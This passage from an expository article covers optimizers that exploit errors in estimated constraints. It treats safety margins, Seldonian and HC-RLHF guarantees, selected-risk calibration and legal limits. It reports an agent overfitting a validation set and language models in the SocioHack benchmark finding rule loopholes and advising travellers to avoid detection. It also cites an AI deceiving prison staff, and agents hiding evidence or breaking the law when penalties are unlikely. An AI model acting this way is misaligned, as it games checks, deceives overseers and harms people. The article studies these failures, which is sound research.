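| Higher coverage target | 41, 27, 29 | 29, 23, 20 | 37, –, 8 |
| C-MICL | 48, 42, 33 | 36, 33, 34 | 42, 43, 44 |
| Locally weighted margin | 52, 47, 38 | 31, 23, 21 | 35, 20, 8 |
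| Ensemble of five | 47, 35, 27 | 34, 25, 20 | 43, 22, 7 |
| Box | 39, 31, 28 | 26, 26, 26 | 38, 31, 20 |
| C-MICL, retrained | 49, 31, 12 | 36, 35, 23 | 43, 42, 43 |
| Fitted correction | 42, 27, 7 | 18, 8, 8 | 35, 20, 10 |

At the largest budget, adding a constant to the ordinary 90% margin roughly halved the earlier violation rates of 35% to 49%. But on the two chemical plants, every method without ground-truth checks still had a violation rate of about 20% or more. Some results average fewer than five runs because Thind and colleagues couldn't always match the costs, so small differences between methods mean little.

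The more elaborate methods were not reliably better. The constant margin led to fewer violations than C-MICL in all nine columns. On the Hanoi network at the largest budget, the ensemble, the locally weighted margin and the higher coverage target all did slightly better than the correction fitted to ground-truth checks. Thind and colleagues suggest this is because the Hanoi model was much more accurate, explaining over 99% of the variation in its training data, compared with 76% to 90% for the plants. Small errors are easier to cover with a simple margin. Despite this accuracy, about half of the Hanoi designs violated the limit when there was no margin.

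A small increase in the coverage target can sharply worsen the objective value. With the fixed formula for the methane reactor, most of the 19.9% to 25.7% loss in objective value at the 99% target came from raising the target from 98% to 99%. In the cheapest run, the average cost of the chosen designs rose from 23.4 at a 90% target to 24.3 at 98%, and then to 29.4 at 99%. Such a jump can happen because a conformal margin always equals one of the calibration residuals, and the largest residuals can lie far apart. With the neural network, the loss was 3.3% to 11.8%, but even a 99% target was not enough.

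### Ensembles and staying near the data

The ensemble method trains each model on a different random resample of the data and allows an option only if a chosen share of the models, such as 90%, accept it. This protects against errors that depend on which cases happened to be in the sample. It helps less with errors that all the models share. If every model lacks an important variable, for example, they can all give the same wrong answer. Groups of cost critics in reinforcement learning have the same weakness.

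Ensembles also make the optimization harder, because the problem has to include every model. Ovalle and colleagues used ensembles of up to 50 models for the methane reactor. C-MICL, which needs only two models, was about a hundred times faster, but its objective values were on average 7% worse. The ensembles came close to the target of 90% of designs satisfying the true constraints only when they consisted of neural networks. On the food-basket problem, ensembles of five and ten models both missed the target.

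Another approach keeps the optimizer close to the data, where a model has more evidence. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* compares several ways to define the region where the optimizer may search. A box limits each variable separately, so it can contain combinations unlike any past case. The convex hull, the trust region of blended past cases described earlier, excludes many of these. But with 100 or more variables, almost no new case lies inside the hull of the old ones, so some researchers enlarge it slightly. Others use algorithms that detect outliers.

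The paper's own proposal, the extended hull, requires that an option's variables and predicted outcome together form a weighted average of past cases and their observed outcomes. Suppose the only two past designs put loads of 90 and 95 on a part. The ordinary hull would allow a design halfway between them even if the model predicted a load of 80. The extended hull would rule it out because the predicted load would have to be 92.5. In tests with a known true function, the extended hull generally led to smaller prediction errors at the chosen option than other regions did, and in two simple models it reduced the size of violations.

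Keeping solutions near the data can cost a lot. In the two chemical plants, even the cheapest version of the convex hull cost between 1.03 and 4.77 times the largest budget in the table, and it still left the violations reported earlier. A model may be wrong in the middle of its data as well as at the edges, and the hull does not keep an optimizer away from errors in the middle.

### How an uncertainty estimate can be exploited

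A margin that scales with the predicted error should, in principle, be better than a constant one, because it is large only where the model is unreliable. But the predicted error û(x) is also an estimate. An optimizer that has to satisfy ĥ(x) + qû(x) ≤ 0, where q is a fixed multiple, gains when û is too low, just as it does when ĥ is too low.

In the earlier example of ten schemes, the true limit is 100 and the errors have a standard deviation of 10. Suppose a second model predicts that standard deviation for each scheme as either 5 or 15, at random with equal probability, and the company uses a margin of 1.645 times the prediction. The average margin is still 16.4, but the chance of breaking the law is 67%, compared with 40% for a constant margin of 16.4. In 97% of the schemes for which the rule would permit an unlawful deduction, the second model predicted a standard deviation of 5.

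The result reverses if the predictions are right. If half the schemes really have a standard deviation of 5 and the other half 15, the scaled margin gives a violation rate of 40% and the constant margin gives 51%. Whether scaling helps therefore depends on how well the second model predicts error sizes at the options the optimizer tends to choose. Inaccurate predictions at those options may explain part of C-MICL's poor results in the table. Retraining its error model on returned and boundary points cut violations from 33% to 12% on the methane reactor at the largest budget, but made almost no difference on the Hanoi network.

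### Searching less instead of adding a margin

A company can also select less strongly for high estimates. Suppose it has 100 schemes, subtracts only the single-scheme margin of 16.4, and picks at random from the half with the highest estimates. On average, five schemes have errors larger than the margin, and all five are normally among the 50 it picks from, so the company breaks the law about 10% of the time. This figure depends only on how often a random scheme's error exceeds the margin, so it is the same for normal and heavy-tailed errors. Wachi and colleagues' rule for choosing among several high-scoring answers works on a similar principle.

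The alternative is to take the highest estimate and widen the margin until the risk is the same 10%. With normal errors, this leaves a typical deduction of 93.9, slightly more than the 90.3 from the random pick. With heavy-tailed errors, it leaves only about 25, while the random pick leaves 88. Searching less preserves much more of the deduction when a few extreme errors determine how large the margin has to be.

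A cap on the objective has a similar effect. If the company never deducted more than 80, every claim in this example would be lawful, however the errors were distributed. With ten schemes, the typical deduction would be about 9 lower under the cap than under a 5% margin if the errors were normal, but about 21 higher if they were heavy-tailed. But the company would have to know that no true limit is below 80, and that knowledge may come from the same kind of model.

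Searching less also gives up real gains. In the Bayesian example, where the true limits varied as much as the errors, the scheme with the highest of 100 estimates had an average true limit of 117.7. A scheme picked at random from the top half would average only 105.6. In such cases, a wider margin is better than searching less if the company knows the error distribution well enough to set the margin.

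## Can testing the chosen option remove the problem?

A safety margin has to cover the errors of whichever option the optimizer chooses, and its proper size is hard to know in advance. A company can instead let the optimizer choose and then test that one option. The result is reliable only if the test data played no part in the choice.

### Fresh data and reused data

In the example with ten deduction schemes, every true limit is 100, but the highest of the ten estimates averages 115.4. Suppose the company now commissions a new estimate of the chosen scheme's limit, with an independent error. The new estimate averages 100, because the software picked the scheme for having a large original error, and the new error doesn't depend on the original one. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give the same justification for holding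 back part of a dataset in machine learning. A model fitted without the held-out cases is independent of them, so its accuracy on those cases is a valid estimate of its accuracy on new ones.

An unbiased estimate can still be wrong. The new one has a standard deviation of 10, and the company would need to average 25 such estimates, with independent errors, to reduce that to 2.

Using the same test data repeatedly brings the bias back. Suppose the company has 100 court rulings, half of them favourable, and wants a model that predicts them. It generates 101 models that guess at random and learns only whether each one got more than half of the rulings right. It reverses the guesses of every model that did not, then takes a majority vote of all 101. On average the vote gets about 79 of the 100 rulings right, but on new rulings it is right only half the time. Each test result reveals a little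 about the 100 rulings, and the vote combines that information.

If the company fixes its list of options before the test, it can correct for the length of the list, as the simpler certification method for guardrail prompts does. That correction fails when earlier results influence what the company tries next. In that case, the company can limit how much the test reveals, as CRISP does. Dwork and colleagues show why this works: k yes-or-no answers can lead the company to at most 2^k different options, so the chance of a misleading result is at most 2^k times the chance for a single option. Ten answers multiply that chance by up to 1,024, which is acceptable if it was originally one in a million.

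In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) told AI agents developing machine learning models only whether each new model had beaten the best one so far. With 5,000 validation cases, 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the measured error is within 2.4 percentage points of the true error for the first model and within 4.7 points for the seventh, with 95% confidence that all seven bounds hold at once. The agents did as well with these yes-or-no answers as with full scores.

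The harm from reusing validation data depends on how strongly the search optimizes the validation score. Bertran and colleagues found little overfitting when they only told agents to try a range of approaches. When they gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score above all else, the score was more than 10% better than on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A search can overfit a small validation set even without such an instruction. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from its results on 32 of them. Over 34 attempts, the error on the six models used for validation fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

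### An algorithm that may return nothing

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built a general design for learning algorithms around a single held-out test. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure g of unwanted behaviour, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerated failure probability δ. The algorithm a has to satisfy

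Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the data and a(D) is what the algorithm returns. Here g plays the part of the true constraint h. The probability is over the datasets the algorithm might receive, so it covers the whole procedure, including the choice of an option.

A typical Seldonian algorithm splits its data into selection data and test data. It uses the selection data to find one candidate that scores well and seems likely to pass the test. It then measures g for that candidate on the m cases in the test data and computes an upper confidence limit,

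average + t × s/√m,

where s is the standard deviation of the measurements and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the limit is zero or lower, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the user keeps whatever was in place before. With 100 measurements, a standard deviation of 10 and δ = 5%, the average has to be −1.66 or lower.

The guarantee holds no matter how the algorithm finds its candidate, as long as it doesn't use the test data in the search. UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* warns that candidates tend to look safer on the selection data than they are, especially when safety conflicts with the objective. The tutorial therefore doubles the width of the confidence interval when predicting whether a candidate will pass the test. The wider interval makes the algorithm return a solution more often, but the guarantee doesn't depend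 on it.

The selection effect would come back if the optimizer could choose any option that the data suggest is safe with probability 1 − δ. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) shows that the probability of returning an unsafe option can then be as high as δ times the number of options.

One task in the 2019 experiments was to predict the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, with a gap of about 0.3 grade points, according to UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*. The Seldonian versions kept the gap within the user's limit of 0.05. Another task was to adjust insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient without making low blood sugar more common. The standard algorithm often proposed doses that made it more common, even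 though its objective penalized this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it began to find improvements after one to five months of data.

When the data is split, the cases set aside for testing can't help to find a good candidate. *SNPL* (2025) reports that splitting often makes the choice of option unstable or the test too weak to approve anything, and proposes a method that uses all the data for both choosing and testing. With little data, a Seldonian algorithm usually returns no solution. In another tutorial from UMass Amherst, an algorithm that had to keep its prediction error between 1.25 and 2.0 found no solution on small datasets and found one about 80% of the time on large ones.

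The guarantee is easy to misread because returning nothing also counts as a success. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 candidates are unsafe and each has a 5% chance of passing, while each of the 100 safe ones has an 80% chance. The algorithm then returns 45 unsafe candidates and 80 safe ones. It has returned an unsafe candidate in fewer than 5% of runs, as promised, but 36% of the candidates it returned are unsafe. Retrying increases the chance of getting an unsafe candidate, even with new test data each time. If every candidate is unsafe and has a 5% chance of passing, a company that tries up to 20 times has a 64% chance of getting one.

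### A held-out test for chatbots

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the Seldonian design to Safe RLHF, the method that trains a chatbot to be helpful while limiting its average score from a cost model. Their version, HC-RLHF, also limits the average, but it aims for high confidence that the limit holds on new prompts. During training it enforces an inflated bound,

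average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ τ,

where τ is the limit, and a lower τ is stricter. The factor K is

K = 4t_B/√B + 2t_n/√n,

where B is the number of answers in each training step, n is the number of prompts reserved for the final test, and t_B and t_n are the matching values from Student's t-distribution. After training, the cost model scores the chatbot's answers to the reserved prompts. HC-RLHF returns the chatbot only if the upper confidence limit on its average cost is within τ.

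The inflated bound is much stricter than the test. With 128 answers per step, 4,000 reserved prompts and δ = 10%, K is about 0.5, so training has to bring the average cost half a standard deviation below the limit. The test requires a gap of only 0.02 standard deviations.

Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, with 1,000 resampled training prompts each time. It never returned a chatbot over the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, the highest the guarantee allows, 30 independent trials would all succeed only 4% of the time. However, every candidate passed the test, so the trials didn't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one. The cautious training alone may have kept the chatbots under the limit.

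Another experiment compared the two methods at five limits, using the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 test prompts. HC-RLHF met all five limits.

| Limit on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | met | met | met | missed | missed |
| HC-RLHF | met | met | met | met | met |

Chittepu and colleagues trained only one model with each method at each limit, and they caution that a single trial can't establish a failure rate. The pattern is what one would expect if Safe RLHF targets the limit itself and HC-RLHF targets a value well inside it.

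### Sampling error and model error

The guarantee depends on what g means. Chittepu and colleagues define it as the expected score from the learned cost model, minus τ. In the notation used earlier, that score is C, an estimate of the unknown true cost c*. Their theorem therefore bounds the probability that the average of C is over the limit, and it contains no statement about c*. The difference becomes clear when one splits the true average cost into three parts:

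true average = measured average + sampling error + model error.

Sampling error is the gap between the average score on the test prompts and the average score on all prompts, and it shrinks as the test includes more prompts. Model error is the gap between the average of C and the average of c*, and adding prompts does not reduce it.

Suppose the cost model's scores on 4,000 test answers average −2, with a standard deviation of 4. At δ = 10%, the upper confidence limit is −1.92, so the chatbot passes with τ = 0. Suppose also that 30% of its answers are harmful in a way the cost model doesn't detect, and that the model scores each of those answers too low by 10. The true average cost is then +1, which is above τ. A test with four million prompts would bring the confidence limit closer to −2, but the true average would still be +1.

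Testing on fresh prompts doesn't independently check for this kind of error, because the cost model that grades the test also guided the training. The 30 trials and the comparison at five limits also used the cost model's scores to decide which chatbots were safe.

The limit in HC-RLHF also has no fixed meaning in terms of harm, whether it is zero or −12. Dai and colleagues used safety labels that tie a score of zero to the boundary between harmful and harmless. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model without these labels, using only comparisons between pairs of answers. Adding 5 to every score would leave all those comparisons unchanged, so the training data don't determine which score marks the boundary.

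Some evidence comes from outside the cost model. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, and the rest were ties. For a Qwen model, the figures were 49 and 33. Either difference, taken alone, could be due to chance, and comparing two chatbots can't show that either stays within a limit.

A Seldonian test checks the true constraint when the test data contain true outcomes. The students' records included their real grades, so the algorithm could measure its prediction errors directly. For a chatbot, people rather than the cost model could label the test answers. The guarantee would then apply to the labellers' judgments, including any mistakes they make.

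### Selected-risk calibration

Thind and colleagues use true outcomes in their own method, selected-risk calibration. It certifies a safety margin by testing the options that the optimizer returns for a sample of objectives. The candidate margins have the form

η × (1 − θ + θ × predicted error / typical predicted error).

The size η sets how large the margin is overall. The shape θ runs from 0, a constant margin, to 1, a margin proportional to the model's predicted error. For a given sacrifice in the objective (the margin's price), the procedure is as follows:

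1. For each of five shapes, adjust the size until the average price on 100 objectives is within 1% of the target.
2. Solve 300 other objectives with each shape, check every returned option against the true constraint, and keep the shape with the fewest violations.
3. Lock the margin, so that nothing about it can change.
4. Solve 300 new objectives with the locked margin, check every returned option again, and count the violations.
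5. Certify the margin if the count is low enough to rule out a selected risk above the target.

The last step uses an exact binomial bound, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. If N of n options violate the constraint, the upper bound on the selected risk is the largest r for which

Pr(Binomial(n, r) ≤ N) ≥ ε.

Thind and colleagues set a target of 12% and planned to test 40 margins. To keep the chance of any false certificate below 5%, they set ε to 0.05/40, or 0.125%. A margin then passes if it has at most 19 violations in 300. If the true risk were exactly 12%, the expected number of violations would be 36, and the chance of seeing 19 or fewer would be about 0.08%. The chance of seeing 20 or fewer would be about 0.16%, which exceeds ε. If they had tested only one margin, they could have accepted up to 26 violations.

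The five families of objectives may carry different risks, so the count isn't strictly binomial. Thind and colleagues prove that the test is still valid. Their proof uses a 1956 result by Wassily Hoeffding, which shows that among independent trials with the same average risk, a misleadingly low count is most likely when every trial has the same risk.

In the two simulated chemical plants, 28 of the 40 margins passed the certification test. The researchers then tried 30 of the 40 on 200 new objectives each. The 22 certified margins in this group had violation rates of at most 5%, and the eight rejected ones had rates between 13% and 20%. Repeating the certification test on all 40 margins with new objectives changed only one decision. That margin passed with 18 violations the first time and failed with 28 the second, though its violation rate in the 200-objective trial was 5%.

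This is the strongest evidence so far that a company can control the selected risk without knowing how the errors are distributed. The certificate's validity also doesn't depend on choosing a good margin. Most margins in the earlier equal-price comparison still allowed far more violations than the 12% target, so the procedure would not have certified them.

Ground-truth checks use most of the method's resources. One price level took 1,800 checks, 1,500 to choose among the five shapes and 300 for the certificate. A company that already has a margin in mind needs only the last 300. A company with fewer than 300 decisions to make would use fewer checks by testing each one directly, and would not need a certificate. The method is worthwhile when the company will reuse the constraint thousands of times, or when it has time for checks before deployment but not afterwards.

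### When the certificate no longer applies

A certificate applies only to a margin used with a particular solver. A different solver, or the same one with a different number of starting points, may return different options, so the company would have to certify the margin again. If it adjusts a rejected margin, it has to test the new version on new objectives, because reusing the same 300 would make them part of the search. If a search produced 1,000 margins, each with a true risk of 12%, and their test results were independent, there would be a 56% chance that at least one passed.

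The risk also depends on the mix of objectives. Thind and colleagues prove that when the mix changes, the risk can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old mix and the new one, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of objectives. If a tenth of future objectives come from a new source, the guaranteed limit rises from 12% to 22%. The average risk can also hide a much higher risk in part of the mix. With five equally common families of objectives, an overall risk of 12% could mean a risk of 60% in one family and none in the others. HC-RLHF has a similar weakness, since its guarantee assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues note that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

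Showing that violations are rare requires a very large test. In the study of 40 margins, a margin with no violations in 300 checks still has an upper bound of 2.2% on its violation rate. If it were the only margin tested, the bound would be 1% at 95% confidence. Showing that violations occur less than once in 10,000 decisions would take about 30,000 checks with no violations.

Tests of an average can fail badly when violations are rare and severe. Suppose a chatbot's answers have a cost of −1, except that one in 10,000 has a cost of 50,000. The true average is about +4, above the limit of zero. A test with 4,000 prompts has a 67% chance of including no high-cost answers, in which case the chatbot passes with what looks like certainty. The t-test assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed, which is far from true here. Hoeffding's inequality avoids that assumption but requires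 a known range of possible costs. With this range and δ = 10%, even a chatbot whose answers all have a cost of −1 would need about 2.9 billion test prompts to pass.

Finally, some true constraints are too expensive or slow to check 300 times. The complications of radiotherapy may take years to appear, and experts can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. A developer can still run the whole procedure with a judge's verdicts in place of these checks, but the certificate then gives an upper limit only on how often the judge would object, and doesn't account for the judge's errors.

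## What changes when the boundary is a legal one?

The certification test for safety margins used 300 ground-truth checks, which a simulator can run in advance. For a tax scheme, the nearest equivalent is a ruling by a court or the tax authority. A ruling can take years and often comes only after the company has filed its return. It may also depend on a word such as "reasonable" or "substantial", which judges interpret differently. An estimate of a legal limit is therefore harder to check, and it is less clear what would make it wrong.

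### What a legality estimate predicts

A model of legality might predict what the text of the law means, how a court would rule, or how likely a penalty is. In the patent example, the company claims a deduction of $46 million, but a court would allow only $40 million. Suppose the statute, read literally, allows $46 million, and the tax authority audits 5% of such returns. A model of the literal text is right to accept the claim. A model of court rulings that accepts it overestimates the allowed deduction by $6 million. A model of enforcement is right to give the claim a 95% chance of escaping a penalty, even though a court would reject it.

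The predictions also depend on different facts. *Concept of Legal Uncertainty* (Davis) mentions ambiguous texts, arbitrary ways of selecting judges and wide discretion for law enforcement officials as causes of legal uncertainty. An ambiguous text makes all three predictions harder, but officials' discretion mainly affects the chance of a penalty.

Someone who wants only the enforcement model resembles the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because it lets him predict what will happen to him. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) uses this figure to describe AI agents that break the law whenever they benefit from doing so. An optimizer that treats a low chance of a penalty as permission will knowingly break the law. *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?* (Feldman and Teichman, 2009) showed that people respond differently to uncertainty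 about whether conduct is unlawful than to uncertainty about whether anyone will enforce the law, although economists usually multiply the two probabilities together.

An agent could rely on its own reading of the law instead of predicting how a court would rule. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and unsettle the legal order by acting on them. Predicting a court's decision ties the agent to an accepted authority, but some rules that bind governments are unlikely to come before a court. The prediction also has to leave out the agent's own influence on the outcome. Hiding evidence or bribing a judge would make a favourable ruling more likely without making the conduct lawful, so an agent that included the effects of such steps in its prediction could lower ĥ(x) without changing h(x).

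Even the best prediction of a ruling is usually a probability. *Probabilistic Compliance* (Raskolnikov, 2017) gives the example of a company that can sell a business tax-free if it transfers "substantially all" of its assets. Its lawyers might think the threshold is most likely 60%, probably between 50% and 70%, and almost certainly between 40% and 80%. A transfer of 60% then has about an even chance of qualifying. Some legal rules require only that a position be more likely than not to succeed. An optimizer with a perfect model would transfer just over 60%, satisfy such a rule, and still lose nearly half of such cases in court.

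### Agents designed to follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should refuse illegal actions even when the people they work for order them. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader research field that includes making AI systems comply with the law, adapting methods of legal interpretation to guide their decisions, and borrowing legal structures such as the duties an employee owes an employer. One technical measure it discusses, a filter that checks instructions and proposed actions against legal sources, is an estimated constraint.

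Both proposals depend on automated legal judgement. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, while language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. They argue from the trend that capable agents will reason about law fairly reliably by the time they are widely used. Current models are far better than GPT-4, but Kolt and colleagues point out that most tests measure how well a system performs legal tasks, not whether it obeys the law while doing other work.

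O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that some agents should have to reach a minimum test score before deployment. If the test used only ordinary legal questions, the score would be a weak guarantee for an agent that optimizes, just as a margin that covers errors on random options is a weak guarantee for the option an optimizer chooses. Kolt and colleagues recommend testing agents in realistic tasks and having experts search for failures. They also warn that developers who train for a benchmark may inadvertently teach systems to break the law in ways that are hard to detect.

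An agent can also search among readings of the law. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how anyone could tell whether an agent is following a reasonable interpretation in good faith or rationalizing what it wants to do. Human lawyers face a similar pressure. Raskolnikov argues that clients push their lawyers to approve cheaper and less compliant positions, which makes the lawyers' readings of a vague standard steadily more lenient unless the government intervenes. Lawyers also tend to settle on a common reading without official guidance, and then feel more certain even though the law is no clearer. Agreement among advisers is therefore weak evidence that they are right, as it was among cost critics trained on the same data.

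### Loopholes in simulated rules

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a language model optimizes within a set of rules. Its benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems in fields such as finance, healthcare and immigration. For 32 of them, the researchers took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 systems contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 place those same loopholes in invented worlds.

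In each system, the model reads the rules, the scoring criteria and a list of patches, then writes a plan in ordinary language, without being told to look for loopholes. A second language model translates the plan into actions, simulates their effects and computes a score. A compliance filter gives no reward to a plan that violates any patch. Plans that pass get a larger reward if they score higher than others in the same group, and a larger one still if they beat the best score so far. When a plan succeeds by exploiting a loophole, the software adds a patch that closes it, so the model has to find another.

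The table compares reinforcement learning with three methods that leave the model's weights unchanged and generate the same number of plans. Best-of-N generates all its plans in one pass. Repeated prompting shows the model the growing list of patches, and evolutionary search recombines and alters earlier attempts. Recall is the share of known amendments whose matching loophole a method found. Precision is the share of a method's strategies that matched a known amendment.

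| | Historical, recall | Historical, precision | Planted, recall | Fictional, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the historical rules, but its recall was only 7.5 percentage points higher than that of best-of-N, and it had no lead on the other two sets. A model that simply wrote many plans could therefore probably have found most of the same historical loopholes. Some of these loopholes may also have been in the model's original training data, because the researchers took them from news reports, forums and policy documents. The results in invented worlds suggest that memory is not the whole explanation. A language model matched the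 strategies to the amendments, and its matches agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

### Is a loophole an error in an estimate?

A plan that uses a loophole complies with the text of the rule but defeats its purpose. If the text is the true constraint, the plan is a case of a defective rule, like the "Double Irish". SocioHack is an example of selecting for lenient errors only if we treat the purpose as the true constraint h and the text as ĥ, lawmakers' imperfect written estimate of it. A loophole is then a place where the text is too lenient, and the later amendment is evidence that lawmakers thought so too.

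Whether this is a fair description of the law depends partly on the court. Kolt and colleagues list both textualism, which stays close to a law's words, and purposivism, which also considers its aim, among the methods an AI system might follow. A model based only on the words may underestimate the real limit in a purposive court but be right in a textualist one, in which case the company is entitled to its result until someone changes the rule.

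One of the SocioHack simulations, based on the American rules for generic drugs, contains both situations. Under those rules, a patent dispute could delay a competitor's approval by 30 months. The trained model found a way to obtain several such delays, a practice Congress had stopped with a new statute in 2003. It also found settlements that give a patent holder more time without competition. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that such settlements could violate antitrust law if the patent holder paid the competitor. That ruling applied existing law, so a company that had treated these settlements as a safe loophole might already have been breaking the law.

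The experiment also doesn't measure selected risk. Liu and colleagues counted how many known loopholes each method found, not how often the highest-scoring plan defeated a rule's purpose or how much more often it did so than an ordinary plan. The compliance filter checks plans only against the list of patches, not the whole law, so a plan that passes may still be unlawful. In the airline simulation, the model recommended buying a ticket with a connection in the real destination and skipping the last flight. It also advised travellers not to link their frequent flyer accounts to these bookings, which helps them avoid detection but doesn't make the bookings compliant.

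Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of real economic damage. The results show that a written limit can be a poor guide to what its writers wanted once a model searches among the options it allows. In five 100-round simulations, the model kept finding loopholes after patches were added, and some later plans used the same mechanism as before, reworded to comply with the patch. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring criteria by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found.

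### How people behave near an unclear line

People who bear the penalty for a violation have a reason to consider how uncertain the limit is. The standard economic analysis comes from Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper that preceded the better-known article by Craswell and Calfee (1986), *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*. In their model, a person chooses a level of activity x, such as how fast to drive, without knowing where a court will later set the limit. The activity is worth B(x) to the person and causes an expected harm of L(x) to others. F(x) is the probability that the limit turns out to be below x. If a person who exceeds the limit has to pay for all the harm, the expected gain is

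B(x) − F(x)L(x).

Let x* be the level that is best for society, where one more unit of activity adds as much harm as benefit. At that level, the slope of the person's gain is

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*).

The term with a plus sign is the incentive to go further, since the person pays for the extra harm only if the court finds a violation. The term with a minus sign is the incentive to hold back, since doing a little less lowers the chance of having to pay for all the harm. If the minus term is larger, the person stays below x*, even if the court is as likely to be too lenient as too strict. But if the person pays only for the harm beyond the legal limit, the minus term disappears and uncertainty can only encourage people to overstep.

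In *Legal Error (Proofs)*, Schwartz (1998) reports that people usually err on the side of caution when they must pay for all the harm, unless judges' views vary widely. Grady and Kahan object that people are liable only for harm that the required care would have prevented. In Kahan's example, someone builds a fence one foot too low around a cricket ground. The builder isn't liable for a ball that would also have cleared a fence of the proper height, and so has no reason to build higher than is sensible. Schwartz thinks courts may follow either approach, depending on how easy it is to tell which harm was avoidable. He also notes that there is no evidence on how often courts err or how people respond.

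The tax example shows how much the penalty matters. Suppose the company has one scheme, and the limit a court will set is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The company always faces an audit and wants the highest expected profit.

| If the court finds the claim too high | Company's best claim | Chance that it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| The company loses the whole deduction | 84 | 6% |
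| It repays the tax on the excess, plus 20% | 110 | 83% |
| It repays only the tax on the excess | as much as possible | almost 100% |

An optimizer that only has to satisfy an estimated limit of 100 would claim 100 in every row and exceed the true limit half the time. A severe penalty would not make it claim less, because the penalty is in neither its objective nor its constraint.

The optimizer also doesn't respond to how vague the law is. If the standard deviation rises from 10 to 30, a company that stands to lose the whole deduction lowers its claim from 84 to 77, but the optimizer still claims 100. When the optimizer breaks the limit, it does so by an average of 24 instead of 8. Even with its lower claim, the company's chance of exceeding the limit rises from 6% to 23%. In Raskolnikov's simulations, too, clearer law tends to raise both compliance and private gains. This fits Baker and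 Raskolnikov's observation in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large corporations lobby for clear rules even when those rules are less favourable to them.

Weak enforcement can remove the company's caution too. If the authority audits only one return in ten, the risk of losing the whole deduction no longer stops the company from claiming more. The claim would return to 84 if a company caught exceeding the limit had to pay ten times the tax it had saved. Raskolnikov argues that penalties should be raised in this way to offset the chance of escaping detection, but not to offset doubt about the law itself. Otherwise even a claim that was very likely lawful would carry an enormous penalty, and a vague standard would become an outright ban.

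A developer could give an AI agent the same incentive by including its owner's expected penalties in its objective. The agent would stay well within an unclear legal limit if the penalty were large and likely. But it would break the law whenever the expected gain exceeded the expected penalty, like the agents that O'Keefe and colleagues warn against. They describe an AI system that runs a prison and deceives the staff into withholding a prisoner's medicine. Under American law, the prisoner could sue a human warden who did this, but might have no one to sue if an AI system did. An agent that considered only penalties would then have little reason not to deceive the staff.

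### Remedies that depend on a ruling

If a tax authority rules on a scheme in advance and is bound by its answer, a company can safely use a scheme the authority has approved, even if a court would have decided otherwise. But a company that keeps submitting schemes may eventually get an unlawful one approved by mistake, as it might if a second model did the checking. Limiting the number of requests, or charging for each one, would make this less likely.

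Officials may also be slow to clarify the law. In 2004 the US Congress introduced a harsh tax regime for companies that move their legal home abroad, except those with "substantial business activities" in the new country. According to Raskolnikov, the authorities took ten years and three attempts to define that term. They started with a test that weighed several factors and ended up requiring a company to have 25% of its employees, pay, assets and income there. A fixed threshold like this removes most of the estimation error, but companies can still stop at exactly 25%, so the rule serves its purpose only if the threshold is right.

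Past rulings are a poor substitute for new ones when a company sets a safety margin. Schwartz notes that people sue only if they expect to recover more than the lawsuit costs, so many disputes never reach a court. Past rulings may therefore be little help in judging the unusual schemes that an optimizer selects. Courts and legislatures can also change the limit, sometimes because someone exploited it, and a certificate based on the old limit would no longer apply.

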